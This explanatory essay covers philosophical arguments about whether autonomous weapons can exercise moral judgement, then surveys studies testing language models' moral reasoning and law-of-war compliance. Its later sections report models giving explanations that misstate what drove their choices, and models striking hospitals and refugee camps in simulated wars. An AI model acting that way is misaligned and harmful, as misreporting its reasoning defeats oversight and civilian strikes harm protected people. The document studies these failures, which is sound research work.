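1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

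A further premise connects this to war: anyone who decides whom to kill must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

To support the second step, Purves and colleagues cite John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell thought that however subtle a set of rules is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Purves and colleagues also cite Dancy's doubts about moral principles. Many philosophers who do believe in principles accept that applying them requires judgement. For example, a pilot following a rule against excessive civilian harm must still judge whether one taxi driver's death is excessive.

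Purves and colleagues say much less in defence of the first step. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a computer has to follow discrete instructions and that no set of instructions could replicate people's tacit knowledge. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of cases, or that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain.

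The word "codifiable" is ambiguous. It may mean that someone could write moral judgement down as a list of principles. McDowell and Dancy give good reasons to doubt this, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need such a list. "Codifiable" may instead mean that some computer program could produce the same judgements. A learning machine does need that to be possible, but doubts about such a list don't show that it is impossible. With either meaning, one of the premises lacks support. Dancy did not think his doubts ruled out a machine that learned.

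Purves and colleagues could argue without referring to codes and say directly what a computer lacks. They leave open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they think no programmed machine could have any of these. If they are right, they say, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". That answers the complaint that their objection depends on current technology, but it doesn't make the premises more certain. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people who say what machines can never do have often been wrong.

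The argument also leaves open how often a machine that follows rules would go wrong. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, uses a distinction between three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if she takes a camera for a gun. She makes a moral mistake if she knows the facts but weighs them wrongly, and a practical mistake if she judges correctly but is so tired that she misses and hits a bystander. They accept that a machine might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. The machine could then go wrong less often overall than a soldier, even if no list of rules captures morality.

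### The right verdict for no reason

The other argument of Purves and colleagues therefore grants that the machine always reaches the right verdict. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as a belief and a desire, or an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the action.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
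4. Therefore, they cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is a serious moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

The first premise comes from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how people may fight. It requires political leaders to go to war with the right intention, and Christian writers since Augustine have also cared about the intentions of the soldiers who do the killing. The third premise depends on what mental states are. Skerker and colleagues think that beliefs and desires probably require felt experience, but Semler denies that they do.

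To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues compare the weapon with two soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill members of that group, but he obeys the laws of war throughout. The other is a sociopath who bears the enemy no ill will but doesn't see the fact that an action will kill somebody as a reason against it. He also kills only lawful targets. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. An army may be unable to screen out every sociopath, but adopting a policy of recruiting them would be much worse. Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy, because the weapons also cannot be moved by moral reasons.

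The comparison with the racist soldier is weak because his killings express contempt for the people he kills, whereas a weapon has no contempt for anyone. The soldier is also dangerous whenever the law forbids him to kill someone he hates, such as an enemy who has surrendered.

The sociopath is a closer match, but some of our unease about him may come from what he might do once he stopped fearing punishment. That worry is hard to set aside, even when a philosopher stipulates that he will never break the law. He also has reasons for killing, such as pay or excitement, while a weapon has none. In that respect the weapon is more like an artillery shell, and nobody objects to shells because they lack good motives. Purves and colleagues can reply that a shell doesn't choose whom it kills. But then the wrong must lie in choosing a victim without reasons, not just in killing without them, so they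 need to show that the weapon chooses in a sense that matters morally.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the argument, admit that it "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot kill for the right reasons cannot kill for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) uses this point to reply that real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, so it is better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. Judged by their reasons alone, soldiers would be preferable only if they were ideal.

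Whether this reply works depends on how much good and bad motives matter. Suppose that, of every 100 killings by soldiers, 80 are for the right reasons and 20 are out of hatred, while machines kill for no reason. If a killing scores +1 for a right reason, 0 for no reason and −1 for hatred, the soldiers score 80 − 20 = 60 and the machines score 0, so soldiers are preferable, although far from ideal. If a killing out of hatred scores −5 instead, the soldiers score 80 − 100 = −20 and the machines are preferable.

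The reply therefore works only if avoiding bad motives matters much more than having good ones. Purves and colleagues have to defend the +1 for a good motive. Such a motive makes a soldier more admirable, but it is harder to see what difference it makes to the man she shoots.

### A contract between enemies

Skerker and colleagues try to explain what moral agency adds by looking at the relationship between opposing soldiers. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill each other, whichever side is in the right. On their account, a soldier gives up his claim not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and those soldiers give up the same claim in return. Volunteers accept these terms by taking on the role, without signing a contract that states them. A soldier keeps the rest of his right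 to life, so a civilian who shoots him, or an enemy who makes him suffer needlessly, still wrongs him.

Their argument against autonomous weapons has four steps.

1. Soldiers give up this claim only to beings that can have duties.
2. A being can have duties only if it understands moral rules as moral rules, which requires appreciating the value of human life.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot do this, so soldiers have not given up their claim to it.
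4. An officer cannot transfer her own permission to such a weapon. If she sends it to choose and kill enemy soldiers, she wrongs them, even if every one of them was a lawful target.

Skerker and colleagues accept that a weapon could obey a rule against shooting prisoners, but deny that it could tell how this rule differs in kind from a rule for matching shirts and ties. In their view, someone can appreciate how much another person's life matters to him only if her own life matters to her. Such a person has chosen some projects over others, has been hurt when they failed, and knows that she will die. Even a sociopath values his own life, but a weapon might keep a perfect log of its actions without any of this.

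To support the last step, they point out that a client lets her accountant see her financial records, but he may not send them to another firm. An executive also cannot hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter.

On this account, a soldier must have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can still grasp what he is doing to them. This avoids the problem of soldiers with bad motives, but it has an odd result. An officer who deploys a machine that feels no hatred breaks the contract, even though a soldier who is capable of respecting his enemies keeps it when he kills them lawfully out of hatred.

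The claim about transferring permission is the weakest part of the argument. A soldier who fires a rifle targets the enemy, and the rifle is only the means. Skerker and colleagues say the same of an officer who uses an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. But they argue that a sophisticated one targets people on its own, so the officer has outsourced the killing. The weapon must therefore be enough of an agent for the targeting to be its act rather than the officer's, but not enough of one to hold a permission itself. Robillard denies that anything could meet both conditions.

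They reply that a weapon without the capacities of a moral agent could still obey the laws of war very well by making few empirical and practical mistakes. That is true, but it does not show that the officer is no longer the one who targets the enemy. It also means that a soldier killed by a crude device has no complaint under the contract, while one killed by a much more discerning drone has been wronged.

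Skerker and colleagues limit their claims. They leave conscripts out of their argument and do not try to persuade people, including many philosophers, who reject the moral equality of combatants. They aim to explain why people find killing by robots grotesque, though one of the three admits that he does not find being killed by a robot more repellent than being killed by a terrorist.

### Respect for the person in the sights

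The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different explanation. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concedes that the usual criticisms do not rule out autonomous weapons in constrained roles against particular sorts of targets, then looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory. He draws on Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even people trying to kill each other must acknowledge each other as persons. Sparrow writes in *Can machines be people* (2012) that letting machines decide who lives treats the enemy as vermin, because it implies that the enemy's actions and circumstances do not deserve a human being's attention.

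Skerker and colleagues think this misreads Nagel, who was concerned with how an attacker selects the victim. An attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and disrespects him by targeting him for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A good enough weapon could make that distinction, perhaps better than people do. They also question Sparrow's comparison with weapons that are evil in themselves, such as poison gas, because an autonomous weapon need not cause gratuitous suffering as gas does.

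Their criticism leaves Sparrow with the claim that somebody must give the target some thought. A human operator who looked at the pictures before the drone fired could meet that requirement, so the weapon itself would not have to be a full moral agent. And a gunner who shells a crossroads gives no thought to the particular people there, so Sparrow has to condemn much ordinary artillery fire or explain why it differs.

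The four arguments ask for different things, and explicit reasoning of the kind Arkin's governor performs supplies none of them.

| Argument | What the one who decides must have | What the governor has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Codifiability | The skill to judge cases that no rule foresaw | Encoded rules and preset limits |
| Right reasons | Mental states through which moral reasons can move it | A calculation that gives the same verdict |
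| Contract | The capacity for duties, and a life that matters to it | Constraints with no grasp of why they matter |
| Respect | The ability to recognise the target as a person | A description that the target matches |

*Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) gives an example of what a machine may lack. An American patrol in Afghanistan, warned of an ambush, approached a house that had sheltered Taliban fighters. The family sent out a young child, supposedly to look after the animals, but the child kept looking at the soldiers. According to Zárdai, the soldiers could have treated the child as a combatant gathering information, but they left without shooting. He thinks compassion probably played a part, since the law contains no absolute ban on attacking a child who takes part in fighting. A governor with an added rule against attacking children would also have held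 its fire, but compassion makes a difference when nobody has thought to write such a rule.

### A weapon that could qualify

On this view, an army could let a machine decide to kill only if the machine were a full moral agent, and Zárdai argues that building one for this purpose would be wrong. To be morally responsible, the machine would need to value things, care about others, feel empathy and reflect on its goals. It would then be wrong to ignore its fear and pain, and cruel to create it only to kill and be killed.

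Sparrow reaches a similar point by starting from punishment. We can call a machine a moral agent only if we can hold it, and not its designer, responsible for what it does. In his view, holding it responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment makes sense only if we could wrong it by punishing it unjustly. The worst such injustice would be to execute an innocent machine, and if that would not wrong it, no lesser punishment could. He concludes that only a person can be a moral agent, where a "person" is any being whose killing would be at least as wrong as killing a healthy adult human.

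This removes one of the main reasons for using military robots, which is that losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. If the robot were a person, its commanders would have to protect it as carefully as their troops. It might also be afraid, run away or refuse to fight. Zárdai adds that a machine modeled on humans might not perform much better than a human soldier, while one with a very different kind of mind might be impossible to understand or hold accountable.

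### The Turing Triage Test

*The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow, 2004) proposes a criterion for telling whether a machine, such as a weapon, has become a person. In its thought experiment, a hospital uses an artificial intelligence to help diagnose patients, and the machine converses so well that callers take it for a human being. After a fire cuts the power, the senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients on life support. She chooses, and the other dies. Then the machine's battery fails, and it starts to draw power that the surviving patient needs. Switching it off would destroy it permanently, and it begs her to consider its interests. No other lives depend on her choice.

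Sparrow says machines will have become persons when choosing between saving a machine and saving a human patient is about as hard a moral dilemma as choosing between two human patients. By this test, it must sometimes be legitimate to save the machine and let the human die.

The test is named after Turing's conversation test, but Sparrow does not think a machine could pass his test just by winning people over, because people readily attribute feelings to robot toys. In 2012 he therefore specified that a reasonable person would have to face a dilemma. He admits that this makes the test nearly circular, because asking whether it is reasonable to care about a machine's death is the same as asking whether the machine has moral standing. He offers the test as a thought experiment that shows what people commit themselves to when they call a machine a person.

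Commanders could face a version of it. Suppose a rescue helicopter has room for either a wounded soldier or a damaged drone, and whichever stays behind will be destroyed. A commander who takes the soldier without hesitating does not regard the drone as a person. If Sparrow is right, that commander can't hold the drone responsible for the people it killed.

Sparrow doubts that machines could pass. If being a person depended on capacities such as self-consciousness, reasoning and long-term planning, future machines might have more of them than we do, and we would then always have to save the machine. Sparrow finds this absurd and concludes that personhood does not depend on such capacities. He thinks a person is a being for whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. He imagines a machine like a filing cabinet covered in lights. An engineer explains which patterns of lights mean that it is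 in pain, and we try to be kind to it. Later she says she was reading the wrong manual. Sparrow argues that nothing could then settle what the machine feels, or whether it feels anything. He suggests that machines with expressive faces and bodies might pass, but later argues that the same doubt would arise about a lifelike android because somebody had designed it.

The doubt shows only that we might be unable to find out whether a machine suffers, not that it doesn't. An army that built a very humanlike weapon would risk committing a serious wrong without being able to tell whether it had.

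### Ways out of the dilemma

The dilemma holds only if whatever qualifies a machine to decide to kill also makes it possible to wrong the machine. But Semler holds that a being without felt experience could act for moral reasons and be responsible. If nothing mattered to such a machine, sending it to war might not wrong it. Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious, though he gives some grounds for this, since empathy and concern for others seem to involve feeling.

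The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the link between responsibility and punishment. Military robots will make mistakes, so it would be useful for them to understand when people blame them and to respond properly. An engineer might build such a robot without giving it anything to lose. Sparrow could answer that correcting this robot through blame would be maintenance, not punishment, because punishment has to be bad for the one who receives it.

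Skerker and colleagues cannot use either escape, because on their account a machine could hold a permission to kill only if it had a life that mattered to it. Any machine that qualified would therefore have something to lose.

Armies already send persons to war, however, and many people think this can be justified when the soldiers volunteer. An army could in principle build a machine that was free to live some other life and ask it to enlist. Zárdai objects to making machines solely for war and sets aside the case of one that has a full life with a period of military service. Such a machine might consent, but if its makers had given it a strong desire to fight, its consent would do little to justify sending it, like that of a child whose parents raised him for battle. Without that desire, it might refuse. Full-grade weapons could therefore be justified, but an army would have to treat them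 as recruits and would have little reason to prefer them to human ones.

### What the target is owed

Critics of the whole view can say that people in war are owed protection, whatever goes on in the mind of the one who might kill them. A soldier who raises his hands has a claim not to be shot, and a drone that reliably holds its fire meets that claim whether or not it understands surrender. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in this spirit that killer robots are permissible. They appeal to the rights that just war theory recognises rather than to the number of lives robots would save, and they argue that the fair distribution of risk matters most.

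Defenders of the full-agent requirement can argue that people are sometimes owed more than a correct result. Skerker and colleagues cite Peter Asaro, who argues that the right to due process includes a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. A defendant could reasonably object to a machine that convicted people without a hearing, even if it was never wrong. But a soldier under fire gets no hearing from a human gunner either, so the example supports the requirement less strongly in war than in court.

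Another reply is that reducing wrongful deaths matters more than whether the killer acts for moral reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier, who has sound moral judgement but is slow and picks the wrong target in 20 of every 100 attacks, with a weapon that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target in 5. Anyone who prefers the soldier must think that 100 decisions made without moral reasons are worse than 15 more attacks on the wrong target, a view many people would find hard to defend to the victims' families.

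The figures are invented, and Arkin's hope that robots will outperform soldiers is unconfirmed, but the possibility is a reason not to settle the matter too early. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban without claiming that, all things considered, armies ought to use these weapons.

To justify excluding a weapon that would save lives, defenders of the full-agent requirement must show that people are wronged when something other than a full moral agent decides to kill them, apart from what it does to them, and that this wrong outweighs the lives saved. Their opponents must show that targets are owed only protection, or that anything else they are owed matters less than the deaths the weapon would prevent. They also need evidence that the weapon would prevent those deaths.

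Purves and colleagues accept that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons were much better than soldiers, and Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether the wrong should outweigh the lives saved. The claim that only a full moral agent may decide to kill is therefore stronger than anything these arguments establish, even if all their premises are true.

Purves and colleagues apply the same reasoning to land mines. A mine that could tell a soldier from a farmer would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, so their objection applies to it but not to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They accept that the discerning mine would be a moral improvement in sparing the farmer, whom an ordinary mine would kill, and that people would have to weigh this against the objection.

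## Whether machines can reason about ethics or only appear to

Language models can discuss a moral problem in detail without consulting an encoded list of principles. Developers train them to predict text from a large part of the internet, then adjust them with examples and human feedback. Zhu and Lazar (2026) note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this was enough for at least some degree of moral reasoning, although many researchers had expected machines to need a moral theory written in code or a machine version of human moral learning. So even if no list of principles can capture morality, it no longer follows that machines cannot reason about it. People still disagree about whether language models reason about ethics or only produce text that resembles reasoning.

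### Right answers and right reasons

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* that distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a student who memorises the answers to an exam may pass without understanding the subject.

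Suppose two drones hold their fire in 100 test scenes of surrendering soldiers. One responds to signs that a man has stopped fighting, and the other responds to white cloth. They perform identically until a soldier surrenders without a white flag, and then only the first drone spares him. For this reason, Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably when many people use it.

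Haas and colleagues describe three problems with testing for competence. One is the "facsimile problem", which Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models have seen most published test questions and the commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that a model cannot answer from memory. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

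Another problem is "moral multidimensionality", which means that many considerations bear on a moral question at once, and whether a fact matters depends on the others. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers therefore need to vary both relevant and irrelevant facts.

The last problem is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so testers cannot always agree on the right answer. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

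Most existing tests do not address these problems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Nobody would call a system good at arithmetic for perfectly predicting people's answers, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

### Noticing what matters

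Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that whoever writes a test case has usually already picked out much of what is morally relevant. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, uses morally loaded words such as "steal" and "save", and ends with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. A reader can assume that the remaining details matter.

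In their first experiment, they gave six language models 12 published cases of this sort. The models had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for a few cases each, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On every measure, each model's answers did at least as well as the human ones, and four of the six models did better at identifying relevant features.

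For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues developed 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at identifying relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. All six still matched people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

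The change was modest. Kilov and colleagues score each system relative to the human answers, and a score of β means that an assessor would prefer the system's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features, so assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Claude's score of −0.35 in the second experiment corresponds to about 41 per cent.

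The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best human answer to each case. In the second experiment they added professional philosophers, who scored no better than the public. Perhaps philosophical training does not help people notice what matters, or perhaps the assessors, who were not experts, could not recognise a better answer. GPT-4o had also helped to rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for that model. The cases concerned everyday dealings between people, so they provide little evidence about war. Still, the result supports Graff's worry that learning machines may miss what matters in unfamiliar situations, at least for some models of that generation.

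### A more generous test

Seth Lazar, who worked on both of those papers, has since argued that tests can also make models look worse than they are. He and Menghang Zhu reanalysed MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the set as a test of the reasoning process, whereas older benchmarks often assessed outcomes. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance.

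Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything relevant while the models had written an ordinary answer, so they asked models to write rubrics too. In a sample of 100 cases, the rubrics from three leading models included 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the human rubrics contained. Models also raised many points that the philosophers left out.

| Model | Human criteria captured by its rubric | Human criteria met by its ordinary answer |
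|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

A test on which Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro may be too easy to measure moral skill, though Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as evidence that even they know enough about morality. A rubric can cover a great deal with general points that fit almost any dilemma, such as "considers the effect on trust" or "weighs the interests of everyone involved". The models' additional points are consistent with this. The largest group, about 45 per cent, concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers' additional points more often concerned consequences specific to the case.

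Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After two language models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. The original wording had therefore lowered scores, but general criteria are also easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could write a good rubric and still fail in a messier setting, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

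### Stated reasons and choices

A model can also name the right considerations and then choose as if they did not matter. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They then had another language model sort the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at stage 4 from law and social order, and those at stages 5 and 6 from general principles.

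About half of human adults reason at stage 4 and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86 per cent of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. The stage hardly changed with the dilemma or the way the researchers posed it. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that produces such thinkers.

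However, a human philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas without being accused of ventriloquism. Models also need not develop in the same order as children. Kasat and colleagues report a more worrying result, which they call "moral decoupling". Reasons and choices broadly matched in most models, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained specifically to reason.

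Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, and Heinz could steal the drug for a selfish reason or a principled one. The mismatch may lie partly in how the researchers assigned stages to choices. But Kasat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models' written explanations omitted what had produced their answers. If a weapon had this fault, investigators might not learn why it fired even from a careful explanation.

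### One dilemma in five wordings

Libert and colleagues ask only whether a model's choices form a coherent policy, which any moral outlook would require. This lets them avoid judging anyone's reasons. They set four conditions.

- Stability: the model makes the same choice when only the wording changes.
- Monotonicity: as the harm at stake grows, its choices shift in one direction and do not swing back.
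- Decisiveness: it does not choose each option about half the time. If it takes an action with probability *p*, its score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.64 at *p* = 0.9.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the model chooses it.

Researchers tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs, with 10,500 runs for each model. In one job, the agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. The researchers wrote the scene in five wordings and at five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. The other jobs involved selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a bank customer about the bank's data policy.

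No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one case. A good score in one job did not predict a good score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 in the chemical leak job and 0.21 in the bank job.

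However, most models either held steady or moved consistently as the stakes rose, rather than responding randomly. Of the 27 combinations of model and job, 22 scored at least 0.9 for monotonicity. The study also covered only three jobs, and each run was a script that led to one yes-or-no action. These data are too limited to support Libert and colleagues' suggestion that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to.

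A high score does not show moral competence. In the banking job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always disclosed the policy, even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It still scored 0.81 overall, one of the two highest scores for that job. A drone with this fault might keep to its first judgement of a convoy even after headquarters had told it that the trucks were carrying refugees.

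### Why the results conflict

The studies gave models different tasks and scored them in different ways.

| Study | What the model received | What it had to produce | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, first experiment | Published cases with the important facts picked out | A moral analysis | People compared answers |
| Kilov and colleagues, second experiment | New cases with irrelevant details | A moral analysis | People compared answers |
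| Zhu and Lazar | Curated dilemmas | A rubric | A language model looked for matching points |
| Kasat and colleagues | Six famous dilemmas | A choice with reasons | A language model assigned stages |
| Libert and colleagues | A job in five wordings | One action | A program counted the choices |

Models could do well on Zhu and Lazar's test and badly on Libert and colleagues', just as a medical student may list every risk of a drug in an exam and still prescribe it inconsistently on the ward. Zhu and Lazar report how much a model captures on average, while the figure of 99 points describes the worst case. An average may be enough for someone who wants a list of things to think about, but an army choosing a weapon also needs to know the worst case.

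Kilov and colleagues also tested an older generation of models than the other researchers did, so newer models may be better at identifying what matters. But Libert and colleagues found instability in much newer models, so progress has not removed every weakness.

### Tests on the law of war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested language models on military decisions by running 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to strikes on a military airbase, a hospital or a refugee camp.

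| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Attacks of this kind violate the rule of distinction. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Expected civilian casualties from strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, such as power stations, rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

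If each nation took three actions in every turn, a simulation would contain 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, so random choices would include about 42 such strikes. The models in the table chose far fewer, but they treated the ban on these strikes as a strong preference, although the law makes it absolute. Arkin's governor could have blocked all of them with a simple prohibition, because the list of actions identified each target as a hospital, a refugee camp or another civilian site.

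Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison, and its casualty figures are rough estimates from a few past attacks.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios closer to the hard cases in humanitarian law, including human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. Li and colleagues built the 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, changed the names, and had experts in military law annotate them. They score whether a model mentions the legal limits that apply and, separately, whether its recommendation respects them. A model could name the rule of proportionality and then recommend an excessive attack, or recommend a lawful attack without any sign of having considered it.

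Li and colleagues tested nine models. The leading commercial ones mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed to run on field equipment broke it in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. A drone may have to rely on a small model because an enemy can jam its link to a large one in a data centre. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models to fit smaller hardware or removed information from the scenarios. Models broke the law less often when they had to reason step by step before answering, which is some evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice, even if it does not fully explain it. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready to act autonomously in combat.

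*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules. According to gentic.news, the benchmark has 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Passing such a test would not show much about how a weapon would behave, though failing it would be alarming. Haas and colleagues mention a study in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

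Even a good written test leaves out the people and equipment around the model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the whole system, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that performs acceptably on a fixed set of questions may behave very differently in a headquarters where people must handle thousands of its outputs under pressure.

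### From a description to a camera

In all these experiments, someone had already described the situation in words for the model, but a drone would have to start from sensor data. Suppose its camera software reports "stationary vehicle, one heat source", while a different program reports the same image as "man asleep in a taxi". The second program has already identified the morally relevant fact, which Kilov and colleagues found hard for some models. If the drone passes only the first report to a language model, the model may never account for the possibility that an innocent man could die.

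Suppose the camera software detects the driver in 80 of 100 such scenes, and the language model makes the right judgement in 90 per cent of the scenes where it receives a correct report. It then makes the right judgement from a correct report in 72 scenes, which is 90 per cent of those 80. Better moral reasoning could raise that number to at most 80, because in the other 20 scenes the model's input does not include the driver.

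Engineers could eliminate the written report by having a single model process the images and make the judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite a test of this kind, EgoNormia, in which models had to identify which social norms applied in first-person videos. The best models performed far worse than humans. They also cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. Battlefield images are full of irrelevant details, and an enemy could add more on purpose.

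A drone would also see the same taxi from many angles and in different light. Like the five wordings in Libert and colleagues' experiment, these changes make no moral difference. If they changed the drone's decision as much as rewording changed some models' choices, the driver's life could depend on the drone's direction of approach.

Models may be good at identifying what further information they need. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash did this better than people. A drone with that ability could circle and look again before firing. Researchers would still have to show that it did so when fuel was low and the convoy was about to escape.

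### Which grade the evidence supports

The evidence supports placing leading language models in the explicit grade of Moor's scale for written moral problems, though they are unreliable. They can identify ethical considerations and weigh them against each other in many situations, including situations nobody programmed them to handle. Arkin's governor does less of this, because people set its rules and limits beforehand. But it is more stable, since the same facts always produce the same verdict.

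Moor also says that explicit agents act *from* ethics, which is close to what Haas and colleagues mean by competence. The experiments do not establish that models do this. According to UAB Reporter, May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a strong sense of competence, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, from the ability to use morally relevant information. It denies that current models have competence in the strong sense, and treats their failures as evidence against a robust form of the ability. None of the experiments tests for consciousness or free will, so they give no reason to put a model in Moor's full grade.

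A language model's grade does not automatically carry over to a weapon that uses it, because on Wallach and Allen's axes a model may have considerable moral sensitivity when it reads a description and very little when it has only a camera feed. These tests give no good reason to place a weapon that relies on its own sensors above the implicit grade, unless it also has something like the governor.

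A weapon could raise that assessment by passing a test in which researchers show it new scenes on video and change one feature at a time. Its decision should change when a soldier drops his rifle, but not when the light fades or he wears a different coat. It would have to be as consistent as trained officers, using the hardware it would use in battle. Researchers could also look inside the model for whatever represents surrender, and check that disabling it changes the decision. Passing these tests would be better evidence of competence than any written explanation. Researchers would need to start with scenes on which military lawyers from different countries agree, because they cannot mark a model wrong on a question that divides the experts.

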